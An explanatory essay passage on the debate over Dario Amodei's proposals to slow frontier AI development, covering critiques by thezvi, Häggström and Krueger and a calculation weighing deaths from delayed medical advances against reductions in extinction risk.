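Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts the last point without arguing for it. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every country took part. The answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of China and how much from confidence in his own company.

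As a first experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. The waits would then total 84 days, less than a quarter of even the shorter delay that Amodei had said would help. Amodei calls the wait a small first step, and it does show that a company can hold back its best model from its own researchers, but it is far too short to give safety work time to catch up.

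David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, goes much further. He told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier AI.

### The cost of delay

People also die when medical advances are delayed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, about 10 million of them from cancer. If Amodei's forecast of a 95 percent reduction in cancer deaths is right, each year of delay in reaching it would mean more than 9 million additional deaths.

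The 60 million people who die each year are 0.7 percent of the world's population of about 8.3 billion. If AI would prevent every death, delaying it by a year would still save lives on balance if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the delay postponed only the cancer cures, a reduction of little more than 0.1 points would be enough. Both thresholds would be higher if extinction would come late enough for people to live much of their lives first.

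The choice between speed and caution also depends on how much weight is given to people not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that for someone who counts all future lives equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to hurry, especially if they are old or ill.

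Under either view, the choice depends on how much safer a year of delay would make the world, and nobody has measured that. The benefit probably varies with the timing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show how powerful ones go wrong. He thinks today's models are very useful for studying this. If he is right, a year of delay would improve safety more now than in 2023, provided that companies spend it on safety and not on preparing the next training run.
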